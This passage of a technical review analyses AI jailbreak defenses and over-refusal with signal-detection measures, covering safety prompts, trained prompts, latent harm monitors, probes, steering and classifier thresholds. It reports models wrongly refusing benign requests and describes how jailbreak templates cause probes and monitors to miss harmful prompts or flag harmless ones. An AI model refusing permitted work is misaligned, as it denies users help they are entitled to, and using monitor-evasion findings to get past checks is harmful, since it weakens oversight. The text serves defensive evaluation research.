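The questions were also easy to tell apart. The team had dropped every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, along with others that a reader might misinterpret, such as one about cheating on a crossword puzzle. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) plotted the same questions alongside OR-Bench's hard benign prompts. Many of the OR-Bench prompts lay near the boundary between the harmful and harmless groups. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly reports that models refuse benign queries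 more often when the queries' hidden states are close to those of phrases that safety training has taught the models to refuse.

### The same models' refusals

Zheng and colleagues also published refusal rates, from which d′ and c can be calculated. Here are three of the eight models, without a safety prompt and with the Llama 2 prompt:

| Model | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | 79% → 95% | 1% → 8% | 3.13 → 3.05 | 0.76 → −0.12 |
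| CodeLlama | 96% → 99% | 6% → 20% | 3.31 → 3.17 | −0.10 → −0.74 |
| Orca-2 | 46% → 98% | 0% → 4% | unknown → 3.80 | unknown → −0.15 |

Vicuna and CodeLlama both show a clean threshold shift, which agrees with the maps. But with 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of each change in d′ is about 0.5, so the test could have missed a sizable gain. On Vicuna, the Mistral prompt and the short prompt raised d′ by 0.5 and 0.2, both within that error.

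The published rates are worst cases. A harmful question counts as a miss if the model complied in any of the 20 samples, and a harmless one counts as a false alarm if the model refused in any of them. Using the counts of individual responses in an appendix, Vicuna's d′ is much higher, at 4.70 without the prompt and 4.73 with it, but the change is still close to zero.

Orca-2's large apparent improvement could be a pure shift. Its d′ rises from 2.5 to 3.7 with the usual correction for a rate of zero, but a pure shift would produce the same result if the undefended model wrongly refused about 1 harmless question in 21,000. A test of 100 questions is too small to distinguish that rate from 1%. The other five models have the same problem, because each started with an FA of 0% or an H of 100%.

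### A trained prompt that moves the two groups apart

If a written prompt pushes every query toward refusal, a better prompt would push only the harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues trained such prompts with directed representation optimization (DRO), which leaves the model unchanged and treats the safety prompt as a set of adjustable numbers. These numbers start as the model's internal codes for the words of a written prompt, but after training they need not match any words.

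The method scores each query by f(x), its position along the refusal direction. Let Δ be the change in this score from the written prompt to the trained one, and let l be 1 for a harmful query and 0 for a harmless one. The main part of the loss is

L = −l·log σ(Δ) − (1 − l)·log(1 − σ(Δ))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when harmful queries move toward refusal and harmless ones move away from it. A pure threshold shift can't reduce it. If every query moves by the same Δ, and there are equally many of each kind, the average loss is lowest at Δ = 0, which is where training starts. Two further terms keep harmful and harmless queries distinguishable and limit changes to the rest of the hidden state.

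Training used only the 200 "How to" questions. These are the average results over the eight models, starting from the Llama 2 prompt:

| | No prompt | Written prompt | Trained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful compliance, AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Harmful compliance, AdvBench with a jailbreak | 54.1% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Refusals of new harmless questions | not averaged | 7.1% | 2.0% |

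MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests. On the unattacked AdvBench requests, the trained prompt raised H while lowering FA, which a threshold shift alone cannot do. Calculated from the averages, d′ was about 2.7 with the written prompt and 4.2 with the trained one.

The harmless questions came from the same process as the training questions, so the fall in FA may not carry over to other kinds of requests. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because the team ran no benign requests in the same format. The attack was also a mild test, since it raised average compliance by only five points without a prompt. Others had developed it against Llama 2.

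Removing parts of the loss gave the most informative result. The recognition term rewards the model for keeping harmful and harmless queries distinguishable, and the refusal term moves queries along the refusal direction. With the recognition term but not the refusal term, compliance on AdvBench was 10.0%, barely below the 10.3% with the written prompt. With the refusal term but not the recognition term, it fell to 0.5%, so these models could evidently already recognize harmful queries.

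When Zheng and colleagues looked for the words closest to the trained numbers, they mostly recovered the original prompt. The improvement came from small changes that ordinary text apparently can't express, so the result doesn't show that better wording could do the same.

### Refusal probabilities under 28 defenses

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar distinction to many more defenses in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* They studied 28 defenses, of which 13 were single methods and 15 were combinations. They worked mainly with the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text.

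They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and took the probability it gave to the "refuse" option as its refusal probability. Two measures then describe a defense:

- Mean shift is the change in the average refusal probability, calculated separately for harmful and benign requests.
- Distance change is the change in how far apart the two distributions of refusal probability lie, measured for instance by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

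Long and colleagues call a defense a "safety shift" if it makes the model more likely to refuse both harmful and benign requests, without necessarily widening the gap between the two refusal probabilities. They call it "harmfulness discrimination" if it widens that gap by raising refusal of harmful requests or lowering refusal of benign ones. They class reminders and safety training as safety shifts, and methods that first caption the image or work out the user's intention as harmfulness discrimination.

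These labels come from the model's answers when it was asked to classify requests. The model refused more often when classifying requests than when simply responding to them, and the defenses widened this difference. Across defenses, the rank correlation between the hit rates in the two settings was only 0.59.

Long and colleagues also counted refusals in actual responses, so we can check the labels against those counts. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model on MOSSBench, which contains benign requests that look risky.

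| Defense | Label in the paper | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 4% | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| "Responsible" reminder | Safety shift | 47% | 8% | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Safety policy in the prompt | Safety shift | 34% | 3% | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| Safe examples in the prompt | Safety shift | 52% | 8% | 1.46 | 0.68 |
| Safety fine-tuning | Safety shift | 49% | 12% | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Image caption first | Discrimination | 27% | 6% | 0.94 | 1.08 |
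| Intention analysis first | Discrimination | 26% | 3% | 1.24 | 1.26 |

Intention analysis barely increased d′. It slightly raised the refusal threshold, so the model refused fewer requests, both benign and harmful. Captioning lowered d′ compared with no defense, while all three reminders increased it a little. None of the changes in d′ is much larger than its standard error (0.22 to 0.26), so the table does not prove the opposite of the labels either.

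The pattern varies across the other tests. On the smaller model, intention analysis had the largest gain of any defense on MOSSBench (0.68), although this depends on two or three wrongful refusals out of 240. Averaged over both models and both benchmarks, the three reminders raised d′ by 0.25 and the three methods that rework the request raised it by 0.14. These averages don't support the claim that only the methods that rework the request discriminate.

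The "Responsible" reminder is more detailed than Self-Reminder. It tells the model to examine the image for text or objects that suggest harm before following any instruction. The second benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, moves harmful keywords from the text into the image, so the reminder directs the model to where the evidence is. Similarly, the strong clause for agents listed the faults to look for.

The measured effect of a defense also depends on the benign requests used to test it. Long and colleagues class the combination of safe examples and fine-tuning as a safety shift. It raised d′ by about 1.0 on both models when tested on MM-SafetyBench with benign requests from another study. On MOSSBench, it raised d′ by 0.3 on one model and lowered it by 0.3 on the other.

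### Recognizing harm and producing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced the two processes through the parts of a language model. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both modules add their output to a running hidden state.

The team measured recognition by training probes on each module's output to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. To measure refusal, they read the hidden state as if it were about to produce a word, and compared its support for openings such as "Sorry" and openings such as "Sure". A module's contribution to refusal is the change in this balance after it acts.

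They compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The probes could already detect harmfulness in the raw models. Post-training did not systematically improve the probes, but in all 18 pairs it strengthened the MLPs' selective push toward refusing harmful prompts. This suggests that safety training mostly teaches a model to act on a distinction it can already represent.

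An intervention supports the link between the two processes. The team copied attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the processing of a matched benign one, which raised Gemma-4-12B's refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100 benign prompts. When the team also restored the original outputs of some later MLPs, refusals fell to 16. The effect was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where refusals rose from 11 to 39 and then fell to 14. The intervention had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, so the path differs between models.

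Jailbreaks differed in which process they weakened. The most successful of four attacks produced the lowest recognition scores. Recognition scores were higher for two others, but the push toward refusal was still weak. A reminder that helps a model act on harm it has recognized might work against those two, but it would probably help less against an attack that hides the harm itself.

### Conditional reminders and selected test items

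Weng and colleagues turned these measurements into a defense called Sentinel, which chooses a reminder separately for each request. It reads recognition scores from selected attention modules and refusal scores from selected MLPs before the model writes anything. A classifier uses these scores to predict whether the result will be a successful jailbreak, a correct refusal, a wrongful refusal or a normal answer. In the simplest version, Sentinel adds a safety reminder if it predicts a jailbreak, a helpfulness reminder if it predicts a wrongful refusal, and nothing otherwise. Other versions can use a balanced reminder when both risks are high.

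The table gives averages over eight models. The values of d′ and c are new calculations from the first and third columns of rates.

| Reminder | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals, ordinary requests | Refusals, borderline requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | −2.96 | 0.27 |
| Helpfulness | 68.2% | 0.0% | 60.0% | −0.73 | 0.11 |
| Balanced | 45.7% | 0.1% | 76.7% | −0.62 | −0.42 |
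| Self-Reminder | 41.0% | 0.1% | 83.6% | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Safety | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | −0.54 | −0.78 |
| Conditional (Sentinel) | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% | +0.24 | −0.26 |

The d′ of −2.96 without a reminder is implausibly low for a sensible model because the team chose the test items by how each model had behaved without one. The jailbreaks were ones the model had answered, and the borderline requests were ones it had wrongly refused. The undefended model therefore had to score close to 0% on both, and almost any change to the prompt could only help. This is why every reminder appears to improve discrimination enormously.

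Testing a defense only on requests the model originally refused can be misleading. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 borderline requests. With a reminder, it refuses 70 of those 100, plus 45 of the 900 it used to answer. The false-alarm rate across all 1,000 requests rises from 10% to 11.5%, but a test on the 100 originally refused requests would show it falling from 100% to 70%.

The published rates show signs of the same effect. The helpfulness reminder cut harmful answers by 28 points, even though it is meant to encourage answering. The safety reminder slightly reduced wrongful refusals. Even with no reminder, the model answered about 11% of the borderline requests on a second run that it had refused before.

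Comparing the reminders with each other is fairer, because all of them were tested on the same selected items. The four fixed reminders differ by only about 0.2 in d′ but by 0.9 in c. Switching from the helpfulness reminder to the safety reminder blocks many more attacks but also causes many more wrongful refusals of borderline requests, much as a threshold shift would.

Sentinel does better, with a d′ about 0.8 above that of the best fixed reminder. Some of this lead may come from how the test prompts were selected. The model tends to answer every jailbreak in the test and refuse every borderline request. A system that detects what the model is about to do and makes it do the opposite would be right on both groups. On ordinary traffic, the same policy would undo correct refusals and correct answers. Weng and colleagues guarded against this partly by rejecting, during training, any version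 that raised errors on plain harmful requests or refused too many ordinary ones. They also collected borderline requests that the models had answered correctly, but left these out of the main results.

How they split the data is also a concern. They kept all versions of the same request together, so the classifier was never tested on a request it had seen in training, but they did not hold out whole benchmarks or kinds of attack. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognize familiar types of jailbreak, or typical XSTest questions, without judging harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets.

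A better test would select harmful and borderline requests regardless of how the model had answered them, and include kinds of attack the classifier was not trained on. Weng and colleagues also excluded models with too few past failures, including Gemma3-12B, which had wrongly refused only 29 requests. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that already make few such mistakes.

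### Can models predict their own refusals?

Sentinel needs access to hidden states. Gondil's self-prediction study tested whether a model can report its own tendency to refuse. It used four models that are no longer current. With each prediction, the models also rated their confidence and the harm of the request from 1 to 5.

The d′ in that study measures how well a model predicts its own refusals, not how well it tells harmful requests from benign ones. A model could refuse every question about gardening and still get a perfect score if it correctly predicted which requests it would refuse.

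The models' errors in predicting their own refusals peaked on "likely harmful" requests, one level above the middle of Gondil's five levels of harm. The models refused 57% of these requests. Gondil had expected the middle, borderline level to be hardest, but the models refused only 0.3% of requests there, so predicting an answer was nearly always right. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer only 3 times. Gondil's explanation is that the models recognize "likely harmful" requests as harmful, but need more evidence to refuse than to predict a refusal.

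That reading is plausible, but a model could also predict well without access to its own workings. Anyone who knew how harmful a request was, and roughly how chat assistants behave, could guess many of the outcomes. The study did not compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals, accuracy for the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 points.

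Self-prediction may still be useful for sorting requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating on 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. An operator could send the other 15% to a person. The same rule would fail on Llama 3.1 405B, which was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence.

### Information present and information used

A model can contain the information that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe on one layer's hidden states separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 produced a harmful answer even though the internal danger score at a later layer was already positive.

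Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found the same gap when they gave models tools. They presented the same harmful tasks to eight models, both as conversation and as instructions to call a tool. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with the tool instructions, and the largest drop was on Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%. Probes could detect the harm in both settings. At the same internal harm reading, a model that refused in conversation often made the tool call, so its threshold for refusing was higher with tools. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the prompt told the model to reply in words.

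This distinction changes what the evidence from Zheng and colleagues can establish. They showed that safety prompts did not noticeably improve recognition of easy requests. It doesn't follow that the prompts only moved the threshold, because a prompt could also make refusal depend more closely on what the model already recognizes. In a simple model of this, the score that governs refusal is

R = w·E + N

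E is the internal evidence of harm, with a spread of 1 and averages for harmful and benign requests that lie D apart. N stands for everything else that affects refusal, such as the format of the request, and has spread s. The weight w is how strongly the evidence counts. If E and N are independent, discrimination in the model's behavior is

d′ = w·D / √(w² + s²)

With D = 4, s = 1.5 and w = 1, d′ is 2.2. Doubling w raises d′ to 3.2 without changing the evidence E, though d′ cannot exceed 4 however large w becomes. A probe on E would show no improvement, but users would see more correct refusals at the same rate of wrongful ones. DRO seems to have achieved something like this by training. For written reminders, comparing refusals of matched harmful and benign requests is still the better test, because hidden states alone can't show whether this kind of gain has occurred.

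Added text can also make the evidence in a model's hidden state easier for a probe to read, depending on what the text asks the model to do. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added short texts after the user's request, each beginning "CRITICAL REMINDER", and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each text. They tested the probes on datasets left out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to read the message carefully lowered the AUC by 0.4 points, and an irrelevant fact about the ocean lowered it by 0.1. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the AUC by 3.8 points, and asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6. The pattern was similar on Gemma-4-12B, but the gain on Qwen3.5-9B was small.

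Self-Reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly, not to classify, so it is closer to the added text that had little effect. But David and Fomin removed the added text before the model wrote its answer. They improved what a separate detector could read, and did not test whether the model itself would refuse more accurately if the text stayed in place.

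## Defenses with an adjustable threshold

Moving the cutoff score of a classifier or probe traces its ROC curve without any assumption about the shape of the two distributions. Methods that steer a model's activations have a strength setting that can serve a similar purpose. Self-Reminder has neither a cutoff nor a strength setting, so each test of it gives a single pair of H and FA.

An adjustable threshold lets researchers compare defenses at the same false-alarm rate, as in the earlier lineup example. They can set a classifier's threshold so that it blocks as many benign requests as a reminder refuses, then see which of the two stops more harmful requests.

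### Setting the threshold on separate data

The comparison takes six steps:

1. Divide the benign requests into a calibration set and a test set, keeping all versions of the same request together. Any training data form a third set.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5% or the rate of the reminder under comparison.
3. Score the calibration requests and put the threshold at the score that only 5% of them reach.
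4. Without moving the threshold, score the test requests and report both H and FA.
5. Repeat this at several false-alarm rates, because two ROC curves can cross.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the requests and choosing the threshold again each time.

*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) describes Gradient Cuff, a jailbreak detector whose threshold is set using benign validation prompts. The calibration set has to be fairly large. With 100 prompts, a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate depends on the five highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

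A researcher can also use the test requests themselves to set each system's threshold. This matches the systems' false-alarm rates exactly, which is fair for comparing how well they rank requests, but it doesn't show whether an operator could have chosen a threshold in advance that gave the same rate.

### Monitors matched to each model's own refusals

A latent monitor reads a model's hidden states and scores how harmful a request is before the model replies. It is appealing because it might catch harmful requests that the model itself would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 such monitors on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

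One of them, Latent Guard, compares the hidden state h at each layer with the average states for harmful and harmless training prompts, μ⁺ and μ⁻. Its score is the average over layers of

cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The team read the hidden states at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token before the reply begins.

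The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 benign prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones looked benign and the benign ones looked harmful. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For each model, the team set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts the monitor caught.

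| System | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught | Median gain over the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | | 32.1% | |
| Latent Guard | Last token of the request | 22.5% | −10.2 points |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | Last token of the request | 31.5% | −2.0 points |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text only | 34.9% | +1.2 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text only | 39.5% | +6.8 points |
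| Latent Guard | Last token before the reply | 43.9% | +7.4 points |

The last column is the median of the differences within each model, so it does not equal the difference between the medians. The often-quoted comparison of 44% with 32% overstates the typical gain, which was about seven percentage points.

Latent Guard therefore did beat the models' refusals when it read the last position. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts on which two models disagreed, one refusing and the other answering. Let π_AB be the AUC with which model A's monitor predicts A's refusals on the prompts that divide A from B. If both monitors responded only to the text, a score that predicted A's refusals would be equally wrong about B's, and the two values would add up to 1. The test statistic is therefore

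Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is 0 for a score that ignores the model's decision, and was 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Every monitor with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain of at most three points, and every monitor with a Π of 0.25 or more had a median gain of four to ten points. No monitor had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The monitors that caught more harmful prompts tracked the model's own refusal decision, so they offer little independent check on it.

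A score can improve on the model's decision to refuse or answer because it also reflects cases where the model nearly refused. Some of the improvement also comes from how the team labeled the replies. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, and counted the rest as answers. When an outside model checked 135 of these "answers" to harmful prompts, it classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

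Independent systems can do better than the models' own refusals. Llama Guard 3 outperformed the refusals of nine models and did worse than those of two others. JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities, outperformed both the monitors and the models' refusals.

The models themselves can differ greatly in threshold but little in discrimination. Llama-3-8B refused 63.7% of the harmful prompts and 15.5% of the benign ones, while Qwen2.5-14B refused 24.1% and 1.3%. The difference in discrimination (d′ of 1.37 for Llama and 1.52 for Qwen) is within sampling error, but the thresholds are far apart (c of 0.33 and 1.46).

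### The benign requests used for matching

The result of a matched comparison depends on which benign requests set the threshold. The benign prompts in the study were of two kinds: ordinary instructions with one or two alarming words added, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Matching on one kind at a time gave these median gains over the model's refusals:

| System | Both kinds | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming words only |
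|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

When its threshold was set using harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused 4% of them. The probe looks like a large improvement on the alarming-word prompts because its training data included many harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it had learned to let those through.

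Ordinary benign prompts are even worse for calibrating thresholds. When the team set thresholds on a separate set of them, the linear probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded benign prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%. An operator who had calibrated either system to a false-alarm rate near 1% on ordinary benign prompts would have seen more than 30 times that rate on the reworded ones.

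The main comparison also has a weakness, because the 4.5% rate corresponds to about 24 benign prompts per model and the team used the test prompts to set the threshold.

### Stopping every attack in a set

An earlier study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), fixed the hit rate instead. The researchers tried only to stop models from giving instructions for building a bomb. Human judges used a strict standard to decide which attacks had succeeded. The researchers then lowered each classifier's threshold until it caught every successful attack in a set, and measured the share of ordinary requests the system would refuse at that setting. These requests came from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following. The researchers considered a classifier broken if the share exceeded 5%.

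| Classifier | Existing jailbreaks | Range over the other attack sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short prompt | 0% | 5.8% to 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full prompt | 0% | 6.5% to 36.5% |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral | 0% | 0.4% to 100% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 | 0% | 0.3% to 65.1% |
| HarmBench classifier, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| The team's own classifier | 100% | 0.1% |

These systems are now old, but the measure is still useful for dangers so serious that even one successful attack is too many. It depends entirely on the attack that the classifier scores lowest, so adding attacks to the set can only make the result worse.

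The last row is an extreme example. The team's classifier, GPT-4o working through a checklist, missed one of 321 existing jailbreaks. Because it gave a yes-or-no verdict with no adjustable threshold, the only way to stop that one was to refuse everything. On the other four sets it was by far the best of the six. Since the threshold came from the same attacks used in the test, even a score of 0% doesn't guarantee that the classifier would stop the next attack.

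### Steering with a gate

Steering toward refusal can block nearly every attack and still discriminate badly. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) steered Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that processes text through a recurrent state instead of attention. They did this either on every prompt or only when a probe classed the prompt as harmful. These are the results for the attack that worked best on the undefended model:

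| Defense | Attack success | Refusals of borderline benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% |
| Steering on every prompt | 5% | 86% |
| Steering only when the probe fires | 5% | 12% |

On OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are benign, the gated system refused 46.3%, up from 32.5% for the undefended model. The probe caused this increase, even though the prompts resembled its training data. Replacing the steering with a fixed refusal message blocked attacks equally well and gave almost the same refusal rate, 47.5%. The steering therefore did not help the system distinguish attacks from benign requests any better than the probe alone.

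Steering strength was also a poor substitute for a threshold. In that comparison, only one setting worked. Weaker steering failed to stop the attack, and stronger steering produced incoherent text, which the automatic check counted as neither a refusal nor a proper answer. Measured attack success therefore rose and measured over-refusal fell, even though the model was no longer coherently answering either harmful or harmless requests. Varying the steering strength traces an ROC curve only while the output remains readable.

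In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tuned each method on held-out prompts to refuse a similar share of harmful requests, then compared how often the methods refused benign ones. On requests about crime, always-on steering raised Gemma-3-4B's H from 34.8% to 90.2% and its FA from 1.4% to 68.0%. That lowers d′ from 1.8 to 0.8, though a pure threshold shift along a curve with a slope of about 0.6 would produce the same change. Gated steering had an H of 78.4% and an FA of 19.4%, for a d′ of 1.6. The methods' harmful-request refusal rates were only loosely matched, since H for crime ranged from 41% to 87% on another model. The paper's own method did better on Gemma, with an H of 90.8% and an FA of 2.8%, but it permanently edits the model's weights, so it is not an inference-time defense.

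### A sparse autoencoder beside Self-Reminder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses such features in a defense called CC-Delta. CC-Delta finds features that change consistently when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then pushes them back toward their values for the request alone. An operator can adjust how many features it pushes and how hard.

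The team tested CC-Delta and Self-Reminder on twelve attacks. Their safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness of the answers, and their utility score is the average of a knowledge test, an instruction-following test and a fluency rating. The table shows CC-Delta at the safest setting that lowered none of these three utility measures by more than 10 points.

| Model | Safety, no defense | Safety, Self-Reminder | Safety, CC-Delta | Utility change, Self-Reminder | Utility change, CC-Delta |
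|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 63.3 | +0.6 | −3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.5 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 74.1 | 0.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 70.4 | +0.4 | −5.3 |

On Llama, Self-Reminder was safer than CC-Delta without losing any utility. CC-Delta was safer on the other three models, but it was allowed to lose some utility, while Self-Reminder lost none. A fairer comparison would weaken CC-Delta until its utility loss was also close to zero.

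None of the three utility tests measures false alarms. With no limit on utility loss, CC-Delta reached a safety score of 98.9 on Gemma-2-9B, but its fluency score was zero. Assogba and colleagues also ran about 16,000 benign OR-Bench prompts and found that compliance fell more slowly than instruction following as safety rose. They plotted the results without giving the rates, so d′ can't be calculated.

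They also tried OpenAI's moderation classifier as an input filter, and it scored 79 to 84 for safety on the four models. They gave it the undefended model's utility score because it leaves the model unchanged, so the utility score can't reflect any benign requests that the filter blocked.

Chen compares Self-Reminder with six other defenses on Vicuna-7B and again reports no false-alarm rate. Chen plots attack success against how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model. Self-Reminder took little compute to run but was less effective than most of the others.

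### Benign requests in an attack's format

Most of these tests apply an attack to the harmful requests and leave the benign ones plain. A defense could then score well by detecting the attack's format without judging what the user wants. To control for this, a test can put benign requests in the same format and count how many the system refuses. The diffusion-model study lacked this control, so its large gains against jailbreaks were hard to interpret.

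The rates from Mishra and colleagues show how much the choice of control can matter. The median model refused 94% of plain harmful prompts and 1% of plain harmless ones, for a d′ of about 3.9. In jailbreak style, it refused 24% of harmful prompts and 4% of harmless ones, for a d′ of about 1.0. Pairing the jailbreak-style harmful prompts with the plain harmless ones would have given a d′ of 1.6. These values are rough because they come from medians and the underlying requests differ between the sets.

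Latent Guard did badly on this control when it read the end of the request. At its published threshold, the percentage of harmful prompts it missed plus the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged came to between 78% and 96%, depending on the model. Flagging at random would give a total of 100%, and Llama Guard 3's total was 50%.

Bosco and Srinivasan found a more extreme failure, in which probes trained only on plain prompts had learned to recognize a jailbreak template. The probes flagged every benign prompt placed in the template, on both of the study's standard transformer models and at both steering sites of a hybrid model. On Falcon-Mamba, they flagged 78% of these prompts.

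Adding benign prompts in jailbreak templates to the training data mostly fixed this. On Falcon-Mamba, the false-alarm rate on such prompts fell from 78% to 0%. The fix also worked on the other models, except at one site in the hybrid, where the probe still flagged every such prompt. Templates can also cause the probe to miss harmful prompts. On a different recurrent model, one well-known template cut the detection rate from 100% to 0%. The control therefore needs harmful and benign requests in each format, preferably including formats that were not in the training data.

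### How to give a reminder a curve

Researchers could test a reminder in much the same way by giving it several operating points. For example, they could write a series of wordings that range from a mild request for care to an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt. A second series, of plain instructions to refuse more often, would serve as the control proposed earlier. Each wording gives one pair of H and FA values, and researchers can compare the two series where their false-alarm rates overlap.

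The wordings would have to differ a lot, because in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment the shift in c from vague prompts to prompts with a fallback would move FA only from about 4.5% to 6% at the study's average d′. Assogba and colleagues could have reported a small series, since they drew one of six versions of Self-Reminder at random for each request, but they reported only the combined result. Different wordings may also change discrimination, so their points need not lie on one curve. Researchers should fix the wordings in advance or choose them on calibration data, because if they test many wordings and pick the best, its test score will be partly due to luck.

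The other approach keeps one wording and samples the model's answer to each request perhaps 20 times. The score is the share of answers that are refusals, and the request counts as refused if that share reaches the threshold. Gradient Cuff uses a similar score in its first step, flagging requests that the model refuses more than half the time. The same threshold must apply to harmful and benign requests, which rules out worst-case rates like those of Zheng and colleagues.

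The reminded model's curve should be compared with the undefended model's curve, both computed from repeated samples, and not with the undefended model's ordinary refusal rates. If a model refuses a request with probability p, a single answer is equivalent to drawing a random threshold between 0 and 1 and refusing when p is above it. The ordinary pair of H and FA is therefore an average of points along the curve and usually lies below it, which would make the comparison unfair.

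Suppose a model's probability p of refusing a request is 0.9 for half of the harmful requests and 0.3 for the rest, and 0.02 for 90% of the benign requests and 0.3 for the others. With a single answer per request, the model refuses 60% of harmful requests (H) and 4.8% of benign ones (FA). Refusing only when p is above 0.5 gives an H of 50% and an FA of 0%, while refusing when p is above 0.1 gives an H of 100% and an FA of 10%. Choosing randomly between those two rules can give an H of 74% at the same 4.8% FA. The apparent gain of 14 points over single answers comes entirely from sampling each request many times.

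Twenty samples also give a coarse score, since a request that the model refuses 1% of the time will show no refusals in 82% of such tests. For open models, the probability that the reply begins with a refusal is a finer measure and needs no sampling. In the latent monitor study, thresholding on this probability caught 31.4% of harmful prompts at the matched rate, close to the 32.1% caught by the models' actual refusals. The measure can mislead when a model apologizes and then helps. For harmful prompts framed persuasively, the outside model classified only 17 of 39 apparent refusals as real.

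If the curves with and without the reminder coincide, the reminder has only shifted the threshold for those requests. If the curve with the reminder is higher at every false-alarm rate, the reminder has made the model better at telling attacks from harmless requests. If the curves cross, whether the reminder helps depends on how many wrongful refusals the operator will accept.

Even a clearly higher curve would not show whether the model recognized harm better or made better use of what it already recognized. The result would apply only to the kinds of request and attack in the test. If the test had no benign requests in the same format as the attacks, the model might have recognized only the format. Users would also see less of the gain than the curve suggests, because they receive a single answer.

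## Audits of labels, judges and credit

Every d′ depends on which requests people or models judge harmful and which responses they judge to be refusals. Errors in these judgments change d′, c or both. Several studies have tested the measurements instead of the defenses.

### Harmful requests in the benign set

Cui and colleagues tested the three-model panel that screened OR-Bench's benign prompts and found that it passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe and rejected 4% of safe ones as toxic. If 100 of every 1,000 prompts were toxic before screening, as they assumed, the panel would pass 16 toxic prompts and 864 safe ones, so about 1.8% of the supposedly benign set would be toxic.

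The 16% miss rate comes from a test of only 100 prompts. The published rates are consistent with 75 safe prompts and 25 toxic ones, so the panel probably missed 4 of 25. Given sampling error alone, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, and the toxic share from 0.7% to 3.9%. The panel also cast one of the five votes that decided the correct answers, which inflates its measured accuracy.

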